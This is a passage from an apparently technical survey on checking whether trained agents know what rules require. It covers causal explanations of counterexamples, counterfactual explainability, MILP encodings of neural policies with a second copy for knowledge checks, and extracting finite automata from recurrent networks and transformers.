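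Their main example shows why step 3 is necessary. The rule is that two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, so that an attacker who watches the outputs learns nothing about the secret inputs. In the counterexample, one run has no secret input at first and the other has a secret input in each of its first two steps, and the public outputs differ. If we remove the first secret input, the second one, which made no difference before, changes a public output one step later. Without contingencies, we would have to blame both inputs. With a contingency, we can reset that later output to its original value. The runs then agree, so the first secret input is a cause by itself. The real system cannot produce this altered run, so Coenen and colleagues build an automaton from a chain of copies of the system to generate such runs.

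Coenen and colleagues tested the method on six counterexamples, including ones from a system that leaks secrets, a drone that follows a leader, and arbiters that fail to treat their clients symmetrically. Finding all the minimal causes took between 55 milliseconds and about 1.5 seconds. An earlier tool, HyperVis, highlights events that appear in the formula. In the example above, it highlights the public outputs that differ but misses the secret input, which the formula doesn't mention. Coenen and colleagues report the same pattern in all six cases. This is good evidence that labels taken from the formula can miss the cause, but nobody tested whether readers understand the causes better with the new method. The number of minimal causes is also a concern, because it ranged from 2 to 24 per counterexample, and a reader given 24 still has to choose among them.

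### A cause in a run that did not happen

The tool covers formulas in which every quantifier is universal, so it could handle the robot's rule. Only inputs can be causes, so suppose that the inputs are the two readings and whether a person is in the room. "Enter" is an output, which policy A computes from the latest reading. The counterexample is the pair of run 1 and run 2. Here is what each possible change does to it:

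| Change | Effect | Does the pair still break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, first reading becomes noise | None on the decision | Yes |
| Run 1, second reading becomes noise | The robot stays out | No |
| Run 1, a person is in the room | The robot still enters, and run 2 is as before | Yes |
| Run 2, first reading becomes quiet | None on the decision | Yes |
| Run 2, second reading becomes noise | The latest readings no longer agree | No |
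| Run 2, nobody is in the room | The room in run 2 is clear | No |

There are three minimal causes, each a single event, and two of them are in run 2, a run that did not happen. One of these two is the second reading in that run. Changing it leaves the empty room, the readings and the action in run 1 as they were, but it removes the failure in run 1, because no run with an occupied room now has the same latest reading.

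One could reasonably object that this does not explain the failure, because the event being blamed never occurred. The room was empty during run 1, so the sensor did not miss anyone.

But we have to explain the robot's ignorance, which depends partly on what could have been the case. If someone asks why you can't tell whether a shop is open, "they leave the lights on when it's closed" is a good answer even if the shop is open. We can only explain the robot's ignorance in run 1 this way, because under latest-reading knowledge neither of the two possible latest readings, "quiet" and "noise", would have told it that the room was clear.

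A more serious problem is that the definition doesn't single out the useful cause. Changing the second reading of run 1 removes the failure by keeping the robot outside, which tells us about its policy but doesn't explain its ignorance. Removing the person from run 2 just eliminates the alternative situation. Only the second reading of run 2 points to the sensor. Chockler grades causes by their degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things we must change before the effect depends on the cause. In the G(a ∧ b ∧ c) example, each signal scores 1/3. All three of the robot's causes score 1, so the grading doesn't distinguish between them.

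Flipping a reading in the counterexample repairs the pair but not the robot. Run 2 is still possible in the system, so the robot remains ignorant. The method doesn't turn the claim about one event into a claim about the design, so an engineer has to work out that a sensor which always registers motionless people would make run 2 impossible.

With perfect recall, the failure occurs in run 4 instead, where the robot hears noise and then quiet, as it does in run 2. There are now five minimal causes: each of the two readings in run 2, each of the two in run 4, and the person in run 2. The list of causes gets longer as an agent remembers more, because more events could have distinguished the two runs.

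### When the agent should know the cause

Finkbeiner and Siber also combine causes with knowledge, but they ask whether the agent can know why something happened. Their logic adds counterfactual conditionals to KLTL. Following the philosopher David Lewis, they count "if α had been true, ψ might have been true" as true when, among the runs where α is true, ψ is true in at least one of those most similar to the actual run. In their main example, one run is at least as similar to the actual run as another if it differs from the actual run only in places where the other run does too.

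The example is a hiring system. In every round an applicant applies with a field of work (accounting, sales or IT) and a gender, while a recruiter picks a preferred value for each. The applicant gets an offer if both match. The requirement, which they call internal counterfactual explainability, is

G(¬offer → ⋁_{α,β} K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→_a offer)).

Here a is the applicant, α and β range over the applicant's attributes, and ◇→ is the "might" conditional. So whenever there is no offer, there must be some pair of attributes such that the applicant knows applying with them might have brought an offer.

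Suppose a woman applies for IT when the recruiter wanted a woman in sales, and compare two versions of the system that have the same runs and differ only in what the applicant observes. In the first, she sees the recruiter's preferences after the decision, so she knows that applying for sales would have worked, and the requirement holds. In the second, the preferences stay hidden. For all she knows, the recruiter wanted an accountant, in which case applying for sales would have failed too. As far as she knows, any other pair of attributes might also have failed, so the requirement fails. She still knows that some other application would have succeeded, which is enough to satisfy a weaker requirement with the "or" inside the K.

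Finkbeiner and Siber prove that model checking for this logic is decidable on finite systems by translating its formulas into a first-order logic over runs and times for which an algorithm exists. The computation required grows as a tower of exponentials in the number of nested knowledge and counterfactual operators. They point out that this is no worse than for a logic of knowledge and time alone, and that their requirements nest only a few operators.

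A follow-up paper, *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025), drops the fixed list of attributes and requires that there be some X, possibly spread over time, that the agent knows to be the cause. Their example is an auction in which the price falls until somebody bids. A losing bidder who sees only her own bids doesn't know how early she would have had to bid. Publishing every bid would tell her, but would expose her rivals. Announcing only that someone has made a first bid tells her enough and still hides who made it. Finkbeiner and colleagues give an algorithm for a restricted part of the logic, and their prototype checks both kinds of requirement on systems with up to several thousand states.

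Finkbeiner and colleagues ask what an agent knows about causes, whereas an engineer wants to know what caused the robot's lack of knowledge. The first logic can express the engineer's question too, since it allows K inside a counterfactual. In run 4 under perfect recall, the statement "if the first reading had been quiet, the robot would have known that the room was clear" is true, because run 1 is the only run that starts with quiet, and its room is empty. The fan's noise therefore explains the robot's ignorance, and unlike the causes in run 2, it actually happened. An actual event seems to be the more natural explanation where one exists. However, neither paper uses its logic in this way, and the algorithm in the second paper can't, because it requires the effect to be an LTL formula without K.

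### Cost, rival definitions and the choice of variables

Searching for causes may not scale, because it means trying many combinations of changes. Coenen and colleagues reduce the search to a HyperLTL model-checking problem with one more quantifier alternation than the original, which suggests that explaining a failure is harder than finding it. They respond that the search covers only one counterexample and that most of their cases needed no contingencies.

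Recent algorithms go further, though none of them deals with knowledge. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2024) looks for the causes of failures in logged runs of controllers, including neural networks. Its algorithm first searches a small sample of the runs for a candidate cause and a run in which the failure did not happen. It then checks the candidate against a simplified model that covers all the runs, and refines the sample or the model if the search fails. On a simulated lunar lander with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the algorithm handled 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds. A direct search without these simplifications reached the 1,200-second limit at 55,000 runs, and a general-purpose solver reached it at 20,000. Every cause it reports meets the paper's definition, but the algorithm can miss causes.

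In one case the lander had drifted to the left of its pad. One controller fired the main engine and missed the pad, while another, in the same position, fired the left engine and landed. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour conclude that firing the main engine caused the failure. Engineers want this sort of answer about a trained agent. But the runs came from more than 570 different networks, so the comparison can be between two agents. Such a comparison identifies the bad action but doesn't show what in the failing network led to it.

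Woydt and colleagues instead give an algorithm that finds every actual cause under the 2015 definition. It works backwards from the outcome that did not happen to the combinations of values that could have produced it, so it can test a candidate cause by looking it up. They show that this is feasible for random models with up to 15 true-or-false variables. The robot's pair of runs is about that size, but the 22-run counterexample for the pursuit game is much larger.

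The second objection is that several definitions of a cause exist, and they disagree. When a, b and c are all 0, the original definition gives three separate causes for the failure of G(a ∧ b ∧ c). The 2015 definition gives one cause with three parts, because it doesn't allow us to flip b and c as a contingency while we test a. With Lewis's conditionals, the verdict depends on which runs count as similar. Finkbeiner and Siber show that if the applicant may not consider changing her gender, even the hiring system with visible preferences fails the requirement, because a woman whom the recruiter rejected for not being a man could not have succeeded with any other application. They see this flexibility as a strength because they think no definition of explainability is right for every purpose. This is reasonable as long as whoever presents a cause also says which definition they used.

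The objection about the choice of variables is the hardest of the three to answer. If we describe the broken bottle without saying whose rock hit it, nothing distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Chockler accepts that what counts as a cause depends partly on the model. For knowledge rules, the choice of variables can also change the verdict, so it may not be enough for engineers to choose variables that they can change. If we treat the robot's readings as free inputs, any reading can be paired with any room, so a person could be present while the sensor reports "quiet, quiet". Policy B, which obeys the rule under perfect recall, would then break it.

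We can avoid this by using what the person and the fan do as the inputs and letting the model compute the readings. The system then has only its four original runs. But a reading is no longer an input, so it can't be a cause, and the tool would instead report that the person in run 2 stopped walking. That is true, but the designer can't control how visitors move, though they can replace the sensor.

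## Checking the trained network itself, with knowledge ascribed from outside

So far the robot's policy has been a column in a table, but a trained policy is a long list of weights. The most direct way to check it is to give a solver those weights, unchanged, along with a model of the robot's surroundings.

There is a strong case for checking the trained network itself. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by feeding its observations to the network and seeing that it chooses the listed actions. If an analyst instead checks a smaller model that imitates the network, the network may not share the failures found. When the solver finds no failing run, the result is a proof that covers every starting state in a continuous range, which testing can't provide. Ascribing knowledge from outside also suits this approach because it requires no claim about what the weights represent.

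However, researchers seem to have used this approach only for rules about events over time and about what agents can bring about. Extending it to the knowledge operator K is a small enough change to work out from their methods.

### Turning a network into linear constraints

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, turn the question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). This is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs, where a ReLU is the function max(0, x). A ReLU has two linear pieces, and a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 can choose between them. If x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then y = max(0, x) holds exactly when some δ satisfies

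y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ x − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1 these inequalities force y = x, and with δ = 0 they force y = 0. To look for a run that breaks a rule within k steps, the analyst then builds the program as follows:

1. Create variables for the initial state of the environment, with inequalities that confine it to the permitted starting states.
2. Add constraints that compute the agent's observation from that state.
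3. Add an equation for each weighted sum in the network and the four inequalities for each ReLU.
4. Use further 0-or-1 variables to select the action with the highest output.
5. Add constraints for the environment's response. If several next states are possible, another 0-or-1 variable picks one.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every time step. If the network has memory, its hidden state at one step becomes an input to the next.
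7. Add the negation of the rule, for example that the robot enters at some step and the room is occupied.

A solution to the program assigns a value to every state, observation and action, so it describes a complete failing run. If there is no solution, the rule holds for k steps.

Let p be 1 if a person is in the room and 0 otherwise, and let o₁ and o₂ be the two readings, with 0 for quiet and 1 for noise. A person always walks at first and the fan always stops, so the four possible runs are exactly the 0-or-1 solutions of o₁ ≥ p and o₂ ≤ p. With a single ReLU, the robot can carry out policy A by computing y = max(0, o₂) and entering if y ≤ ½. To look for a run in which the robot enters an occupied room, we add the constraints p = 1 and y ≤ ½. The only solution is p = 1, o₁ = 1, o₂ = 0, which is run 2.

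For policy B, a recurrent network can compute h₁ = max(0, o₁) and h₂ = max(0, h₁ + o₂), and enter if h₂ ≤ ½. If p = 1, then o₁ must be 1, so h₂ is at least 1 and the program has no solution.

### Collision avoidance

Akintunde's group at Imperial College London tried this method on VerticalCAS, a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft. Every second, its networks give the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not descend". In one test, an aircraft was descending towards another at 22.5 feet per second, and the rule required more than 100 feet of vertical separation after three seconds. The solver returned a run in which the system advises a climb every second and the pilot responds by accelerating upwards at a quarter of g. After three seconds the aircraft has just begun to climb, but it is only 97.7 feet above the other one. An engineer can replay this run and see that the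 correction came too late.

Kouvaros, in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, reports that without the bound k the problem is undecidable, even if the only question is whether the system ever reaches a certain kind of state. The states consist of real numbers, whose digits can encode the tape of a Turing machine, so a method that always gave the right answer would solve the halting problem. With a bound, the problem is decidable but can require a lot of computation. Akintunde and colleagues prove that checking their bounded logic is PSPACE-hard and lies in coNEXPTIME. Roughly, this means that even confirming a guessed violation may take exponential time.

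Their logic is a bounded form of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a logic for describing what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. For their main test, they gave each of two aircraft a VerticalCAS system, whose networks have seven hidden layers of 45 units, and asked whether one pilot had a strategy that would put the aircraft at a safe distance after k seconds. For two of the four starting positions, encoding the whole question as one program gave an answer in under ten seconds even for k = 5. For the other two, it took about 5 and 17 minutes for k = 3, and no version of the method finished k = 4 within an hour.

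The agents in this work are neural-symbolic: a network handles perception, and hand-written rules choose the action. An agent's local state has a private part and a percept, which is the network's output. For a pilot, the private part is the climb rate and the percept is the latest advisory. The definition of K uses no other information about the agent. A pilot would know that the other aircraft is more than 100 feet above or below if this were true in every reachable situation with the same climb rate and advisory.

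The logic has no knowledge operator K, and claims about strategies are a poor substitute for it. Akintunde and colleagues prove that a claim about k steps is equivalent to k nested claims about single steps, so a pilot's choice may differ between situations where the pilot's local state is the same. "The pilot has a strategy" therefore means that a good choice exists in each situation, even if the pilot cannot tell which choice it is.

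In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell later extend the method to systems with any number of identical agents. They replace all but a few of the agents with one abstract agent, which records which local states the replaced agents occupy, but not how many occupy each state. They prove that if a bounded rule about all paths holds both for m agents alone and for m agents together with the abstract agent, then it holds for any system of m or more agents.

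The method was tested on a game in which agents must guard a colony. Guards lose health, resting agents recover, and everyone loses health if nobody is on guard. The trained network was tiny, with one input and two hidden layers of four units. Two agents alone can't both survive for three to five steps, but with three agents, two can survive. Checking six agents directly over four steps took more than an hour, which shows why the abstraction is desirable, although some checks that used it also ran out of time.

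These rules are in a bounded form of CTL, again without the K operator for knowledge. Kouvaros's overview describes methods that handle knowledge in systems with any number of hand-programmed agents, but for neural agents it lists only bounded CTL and bounded ATL.

### Networks with memory

Hosseini and colleagues, who check recurrent networks against LTL, start with a fast but coarse method called bound propagation. It takes a range of possible values for each variable and pushes the ranges through the network and the environment, one step at a time. In one of their examples, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

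zₜ = max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) + zₜ₋₁), with z₀ = 0.

z stays at 0 forever, because x₂ − x₁ is never greater than x₁ + x₂. But bound propagation treats the two inner terms as unrelated, so it allows z to rise by 1 at every step. If the ranges satisfy a rule, the rule holds. Otherwise the method has to return "unknown", and Hosseini and colleagues then use an exact MILP. The ranges still help here, because a ReLU whose input is never negative doesn't need a 0-or-1 variable.

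They can also settle some questions that have no time limit. To refute a claim that an event eventually happens, they look for a run that returns to an earlier state of both the environment and the network's memory before the event has happened, since the loop can then repeat forever. To prove that a property always holds, they look for an invariant, a set of states that contains every initial state and that the system can't leave. If the property holds throughout the set, it always holds.

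The results are good for small networks. In the Cart Pole environment, the tool proved in under 12 seconds that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. For a network with one layer of 32 units, two of the four checks hit the 10,000-second limit. In the Lunar Lander environment, checking whether the craft's angle was within a given limit after ten steps took 396 to 553 seconds. An earlier encoding needed 1,392 to 2,241 seconds, and an older method that unrolled the network got no further than five steps. In a test where two or four agents had to reach landmarks, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, and the tests stopped at nine steps.

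None of these networks has more than 64 recurrent units. Hosseini and colleagues replace the trigonometric functions in the environment's physics with piecewise-linear approximations, so errors in the environment model can still produce failures that the real agent would never have.

### Environments small enough to list

If the environment has a modest number of discrete states, there is no need to encode the network at all. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, treat it as a black box. They start from the initial state and ask the trained policy for the probability π(a | s) of each action a in that state s. They add every state that an action with positive probability can lead to, and then repeat this for the new states. The result is a Markov chain, a system in which the current state fixes the probability of each next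 state:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ T(s, a, s′) · π(a | s),

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In their example, the policy chooses "up" in state A with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to state B with probability 0.2. No other action leads from A to B, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.06. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of an event such as a collision.

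Checking time depends on the size of the environment and hardly at all on the size of the network. A game in which a chicken crosses a road had 496 reachable states and took 11 seconds to check, while a climbing game with 40,960 states took about 22 minutes. The analyst also has to keep the policy's randomness. In the climbing game, the climber was certain to have a collision eventually under the actual action probabilities, but the probability fell to zero when Gross and Spieker replaced the policy with one that always takes the most likely action.

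This method, too, computes the probabilities of events over time rather than knowledge. The policy receives the complete state, so nothing is hidden from it. If it received only part of the state, such a chain would be the easiest place to test latest-reading knowledge. One could list the reachable states, group them by observation, and look for a group that contains both a state in which the robot may enter and a state in which the room is occupied. For a network with memory, each state would have to include the hidden vector and the list might be infinite, which is one reason to extract a small automaton from the network instead.

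### Adding knowledge with a second copy

The bounded search of Huang and colleagues looks for an actual run and an alternative run together, but in models with finitely many states. The natural next step is to do the same in a MILP with two copies of the neural system. This construction is derived from the definition of K and the encodings of Akintunde, Hosseini and their colleagues. It isn't a published method, and nobody seems to have tested it on a trained network.

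Call one copy actual and the other alternative, and mark the alternative copy's variables with a prime. To refute "always, if enter then K clear", we look for times t and s and values of all the variables such that:

- both copies start in permitted initial states and follow the network and the environment at every step, so that both situations are reachable;
- the agent's local state in the actual copy at time t equals its local state in the alternative copy at time s;
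- in the actual copy, the agent is about to enter at time t;
- in the alternative copy, the room is occupied at time s.

This is the condition under which the rule is false, so the rule fails exactly when a solution exists for some t and s. Any such solution is a complete counterexample in Busard and Pecheur's sense.

The local state appears only in the equation between the copies. For latest-reading knowledge, this equation is oₜ = o′ₛ. For perfect-recall knowledge, t and s must be equal, and the copies must agree on every observation up to that time. For a recurrent network, an analyst could also equate the hidden states.

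For the robot, the second copy adds variables p′, o′₁ and o′₂, with o′₁ ≥ p′ and o′₂ ≤ p′, and the condition p′ = 1. We can also add p = 0, so that the room is empty in the actual run. Otherwise the solver could return run 2 for both copies, which is the uninformative kind of counterexample that MCMAS may also produce. The solutions are then:

| | Latest reading: o₂ = o′₂ | Perfect recall: o₁ = o′₁ and o₂ = o′₂ |
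|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Run 1 or run 4, with run 2 as the alternative | Run 4, with run 2 as the alternative |
| Policy B | Run 1, with run 2 as the alternative | No solution |

Policy B never enters an occupied room, but it breaks the rule if knowledge is defined by the latest reading alone. That definition ignores the first reading, which the policy remembers and acts on.

There are precedents for both halves of this construction. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, compare two copies of a trained policy. They check rules of the form

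f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every input x in a given range and every small change s,

where f measures how the action changes. One such rule is that a network controller shouldn't send data faster when it measures more packet loss. They pass the two copies to existing network verifiers, and they tested this on agents for video streaming, wireless resource allocation and congestion control. A knowledge check does almost the reverse, since it keeps the observations equal and compares the surroundings. The inputs that Zangooei and colleagues consider also come from a range that a person specifies, without a model of how they could arise, so their method wouldn't show that an alternative situation is reachable.

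*Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) translates statements about perfect-recall knowledge into first-order logic, which an automatic solver can then check. What an agent knows depends on which of the program's variables it can observe. The programs are hand-written, but the work shows that constraint solvers can handle questions about knowledge.

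### What the second copy costs

If one copy has n 0-or-1 variables, a solver may have to consider 2ⁿ combinations of their values, and a full second copy squares that number. Solvers usually do much better than this worst case. In the Lunar Lander results, going from five steps to ten made the check 8 to 11 times slower. Two copies of a five-step run have about as many variables as one copy of a ten-step run, so adding the second copy for a knowledge check might slow it by a similar factor. This is only a rough guess, because the two copies share observations, whereas the second half of a ten-step run continues from the first.

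Perfect recall can take less computation to check, although it is the harder case for ordinary model checkers. If the network is deterministic and always starts with the same hidden state, equal observations produce equal actions at every step. The two copies can then share one network, and only the environment needs duplicating.

Checking the robot's rule for perfect-recall knowledge doesn't require the second copy. By the knowledge of preconditions principle, such a network breaks the rule only if it also enters an occupied room on some run, and a search with a single copy would find such a run. Existing tools can therefore already test these networks against rules of the form "do this only if you know that". The second copy is needed only to find the lucky runs, such as run 4.

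Two copies are needed when the local state leaves out something the network uses, as with policy B and latest-reading knowledge. They are also needed when the rule isn't about the agent's own action. For example, if an observer must know within five steps that a fault has occurred, a single run can't reveal a violation, so the program has to find a run with a fault and a run without one that produce the same observations.

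For latest-reading knowledge, a search up to step k can also lead us to conclude wrongly that the agent knows something at step 3, because the alternative situation may occur only after step k. With perfect recall this can't happen, because both situations occur at the same time. One remedy is to find an invariant for a single copy, using the method of Hosseini and colleagues, and then look for two states inside it that have the same observation and break the rule. If there are none, the rule holds at every step. Any pair found may be unreachable, however, because an invariant can contain states that never occur. For perfect recall, the invariant would have to be a set of pairs of states, which is probably much harder to find.

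Real-valued observations also cause problems. The solver that Akintunde and colleagues used accepts a constraint as satisfied if the error is at most 10⁻⁶, so it may treat two slightly different readings as equal even though the network acts differently on them. An analyst can catch this by rerunning the network on both sets of readings. It is harder to decide whether such tiny differences should count as information for the agent.

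Checking a rule that the agent must come to know p within k steps takes more copies, with one alternative run for every step, so the total length of the alternatives grows with the square of k. Adding copies doesn't help with a rule that forbids knowledge, such as the one about the eavesdropper and the key, because a MILP solution only shows that certain runs exist. When the initial states form a continuous range, the alternatives can't all be listed either, so checking such a rule would take a solver that can handle statements of the form "there is a run such that, for every other run, ...".

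## Checking a smaller model extracted from the agent

If a small automaton chose the same actions as a recurrent network, an analyst could check the automaton instead of encoding the network's memory at every time step.

A policy with finite memory usually takes the form of a finite-state controller. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define one by a finite set N of memory nodes, a starting node and two functions. If the current node is n and the observation is z, the controller picks action a with probability δ(a | n, z) and moves to node n′ with probability η(n′ | n, z). Together with a finite environment, it forms a Markov chain like Gross and Spieker's, except that each state also includes a memory node:

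P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · T(s, a, s′),

where z is the observation in state s and T gives the environment's transition probabilities, as before.

With 1,000 environment states and 10 memory nodes, this chain has at most 10,000 states, which is tiny for a model checker. The standard algorithm for K then applies unchanged, even to rules that forbid knowledge or set no deadline, which a bounded search with two copies can't settle. A person can also read the counterexamples, because each step passes through one of ten nodes instead of a vector of 64 numbers, and a node may have an obvious meaning such as "has heard noise". The current node and current observation together provide the local state that the knowledge operator needs.

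All of this depends on how well the automaton matches the network. For rules about knowledge, even always choosing the same actions isn't a close enough match.

### Learning an automaton by querying the network

Early methods divided the space of hidden states into a grid and treated each cell as a state of the automaton. With only two intervals per dimension, a hidden state of 50 numbers gives 2⁵⁰ cells. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) avoids the grid by using L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L* requires a way to check whether the network accepts a given sequence and whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the network. If the two aren't equivalent, L* also requires a sequence on which they give different results. Researchers call this sequence a counterexample too, although it shows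 that the automaton and the network differ, not that the agent violates its specification.

Suppose the network follows policy B. L* might first propose an automaton that enters whenever the latest reading is quiet, which is policy A. On the readings "noise, quiet", this automaton enters, but the network stays out. L* then adds a state that records the earlier noise.

Running the network answers the first kind of question. The second kind is harder, because nobody can compare the two on every possible sequence. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer as follows:

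1. Divide the hidden states into regions, starting with a single region, and treat the regions as the states of a second, rough automaton.
2. Explore both automata in parallel, shortest sequences first. If the network disagrees with the L* automaton on a sequence, return that sequence.
3. If one region corresponds to two different states of the L* automaton, find a continuation on which those two states give different answers, and run the network on it.
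4. If the L* automaton turns out to be wrong, return the sequence. If the region was too coarse, split it in two and start the comparison again.

They trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and in 36 cases the method recovered exactly the language that the network was supposed to learn. It also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences, but within seconds the method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". The method's main weakness is that L* doesn't tolerate noise, so an irregular network leads to an ever larger automaton. After about three minutes on the email network, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was nearly random.

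Weiss and colleagues point out that even when the two automata agree, the network may still differ from both. Adriaensen and Maene (2024) measured this difference for small one-layer transformers in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*. A transformer passes no hidden state from step to step, so they used the activations just before the output layer instead. They trained the transformers on sequences of length 32 and compared each with its extracted automaton on the last ten positions of sequences of length 100. For five of the seven languages, the method found the correct automaton in all three runs, and the automaton agreed with the transformer on 95% to 100% of these positions.

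One of the other languages was Parity, which contains the binary sequences with an odd number of ones. The transformers processed about 17 symbols on average before their first mistake, and near the end of the long sequences they were right only 46% of the time. Yet in two of the three runs, the method returned the perfect Parity automaton. The search started with short sequences, on which the transformer was right, and stopped when it found no disagreement. On the long sequences, the extracted automata agreed with the transformers only 50% of the time. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) also notes that transformers generalize on parity to somewhat longer sequences, but not to sequences of arbitrary length.

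A model checker would confirm that the Parity automaton always knows whether it has seen an odd number of ones. The transformer loses track, so this result would be false of the agent we care about. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method is faithful when the transformer has learned its language. That seems right, but an analyst trying to find out what a network has learned can't assume that it has learned the language.

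An extracted automaton can also reproduce a network's mistakes. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on accepted sequences, those trained on the language "all ones" got none of the last ten positions right. The automata extracted from them predicted all of these wrong outputs. They lacked the state that should reject any sequence containing a zero, so an analyst could see immediately what the transformers had failed to learn.

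### Quantising the memory of a policy

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, applied extraction to trained policies. They trained one small network to compress the policy's memory vector into units that can only be −1, 0 or 1 and then reconstruct the vector, and a second to do the same for the observations. They inserted both networks into the policy, so that its memory and observations had to pass through a finite code. If performance dropped, they retrained the modified policy to imitate the original. Then they ran it, recorded which codes followed which, and merged all codes whose differences did not affect future actions.

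For the Atari game Pong, this reduced about 380 memory states to 3 or 4, and the machine still scored a perfect 21. It did worse on Breakout, where the original network scored 773 and the best machine 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press a button to continue, and the machine never did. The training data for the code contained few such moments, so a measure of average fidelity could easily have missed the problem.

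In the small Pong machine, each observation leads to the same action whatever the current state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needs no memory. Danesh, Koul and colleagues found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2021) that such machines can be misleading. Minimisation had merged moments of the game that look quite different to a person, which made it hard to say what any state was for. So they went back to the large machines and simplified only how they were drawn, for example by showing a long unbranched chain of states as a single arrow.

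One of their Pong machines had a single state where the next step depended on the observation, and it branched on a tiny shift in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. When they forced the machine to take the same branch every time, it lost no points. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every branch without losing points, leaving a fixed sequence of actions that ignored the screen. A counterexample that passed through the Pong branch would thus show a real dependence on the ball, but a reader would probably mistake it for a strategic choice.

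A fixed sequence could work in these games because they were deterministic. In a randomised lunar-landing task, pruning reduced one machine's branching states from 195 to 184. For randomised Atari games, different episodes mostly produced different states, and the machines were no longer easy to analyse. Danesh and colleagues are unsure whether this is a weakness of the method or shows that the policies store huge numbers of separate patterns.

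### How merging and splitting states changes knowledge

Minimisation preserves actions but not knowledge. Suppose that the robot follows policy A, which uses only the latest reading. A network trained to do this may still carry the first reading in its memory. One extracted machine has separate nodes, Q and N, for "the first reading was quiet" and "the first reading was noise". Since the two nodes always lead to the same actions, minimisation merges them into a single node M. The local state is the node together with the second reading:

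| Run | Room at the decision | Local state before merging | Knows the room is clear? | Local state after merging | Knows the room is clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | Q, quiet | yes | M, quiet | no |
| 2 | occupied | N, quiet | no | M, quiet | no |
| 3 | occupied | N, noise | no | M, noise | no |
| 4 | empty | N, quiet | no | M, quiet | no |

Merging the nodes removes the robot's knowledge in run 1, because run 2 now ends in the same local state. Splitting M into Q and N restores it. In every run, the robot behaves the same way with either machine, so we can't determine which machine is right by testing its behaviour.

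How merging affects the verdict depends on the rule. "Enter only if you know that the room is clear" fails for both machines, as Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle predicts, and merging only adds run 1 to the list of failing runs. But the two-node machine satisfies the rule that the robot must know that the room is clear after two quiet readings, while the merged machine violates it. The reverse holds for a privacy rule that, when the robot decides, it must not know that the room is empty.

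L* always proposes a minimal automaton, which represents the agent as having as little knowledge as its behaviour allows. Quantisation without minimisation tends to attribute more knowledge than the behaviour requires. For example, if the network's memory contains 0.49 after a quiet reading and 0.51 after noise, and the code changes at 0.5, the machine gets two nodes even if nothing in the network responds to such a small difference. The results can differ greatly, as in Pong, where the current state of a 380-state machine contains a lot of information about the ball's position, while that of the 3-state version indicates little more than the next action.

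The larger machine's states may not reflect what the network has learned, which would weaken the case for preferring it. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences produced by a process with four hidden states, so the true transitions were known. He sorted the transformers' activations into four groups and measured how far the transitions between groups were from the true ones. Random labels give an error of about 0.36. When the visible symbols made the hidden state easy to guess, the error was 0.11 for a trained transformer and 0.12 for an untrained one, so most of this structure came from the input and the architecture. With less informative symbols, training helped somewhat (0.22 trained, 0.27 untrained), and when the hidden state was hard to guess, the groups were no better than random. The experiment was small, but these hard cases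 are the ones in which a rule about knowledge matters.

### Summary graphs built from recorded runs

When observations are continuous, L* has no finite alphabet to use, and the analyst may have only a set of recorded runs. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) builds a model from such recordings with a method called CAPS. CAPS uses a decision tree to sort the recorded states into groups, and each group becomes a node. The edges show how frequently the policy moved from one group to another, and each node gets a readable description such as "near the start". A separately trained network estimates the risk at each node, and nodes above a threshold count as unsafe. Storm then checks a rule such as "with probability at least 0.95, reach the goal without passing through an unsafe node".

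The counterexamples are easy to read. In Navigation2, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, one counterexample goes north-east from the start to a node just left of the danger zone, then east into the zone.

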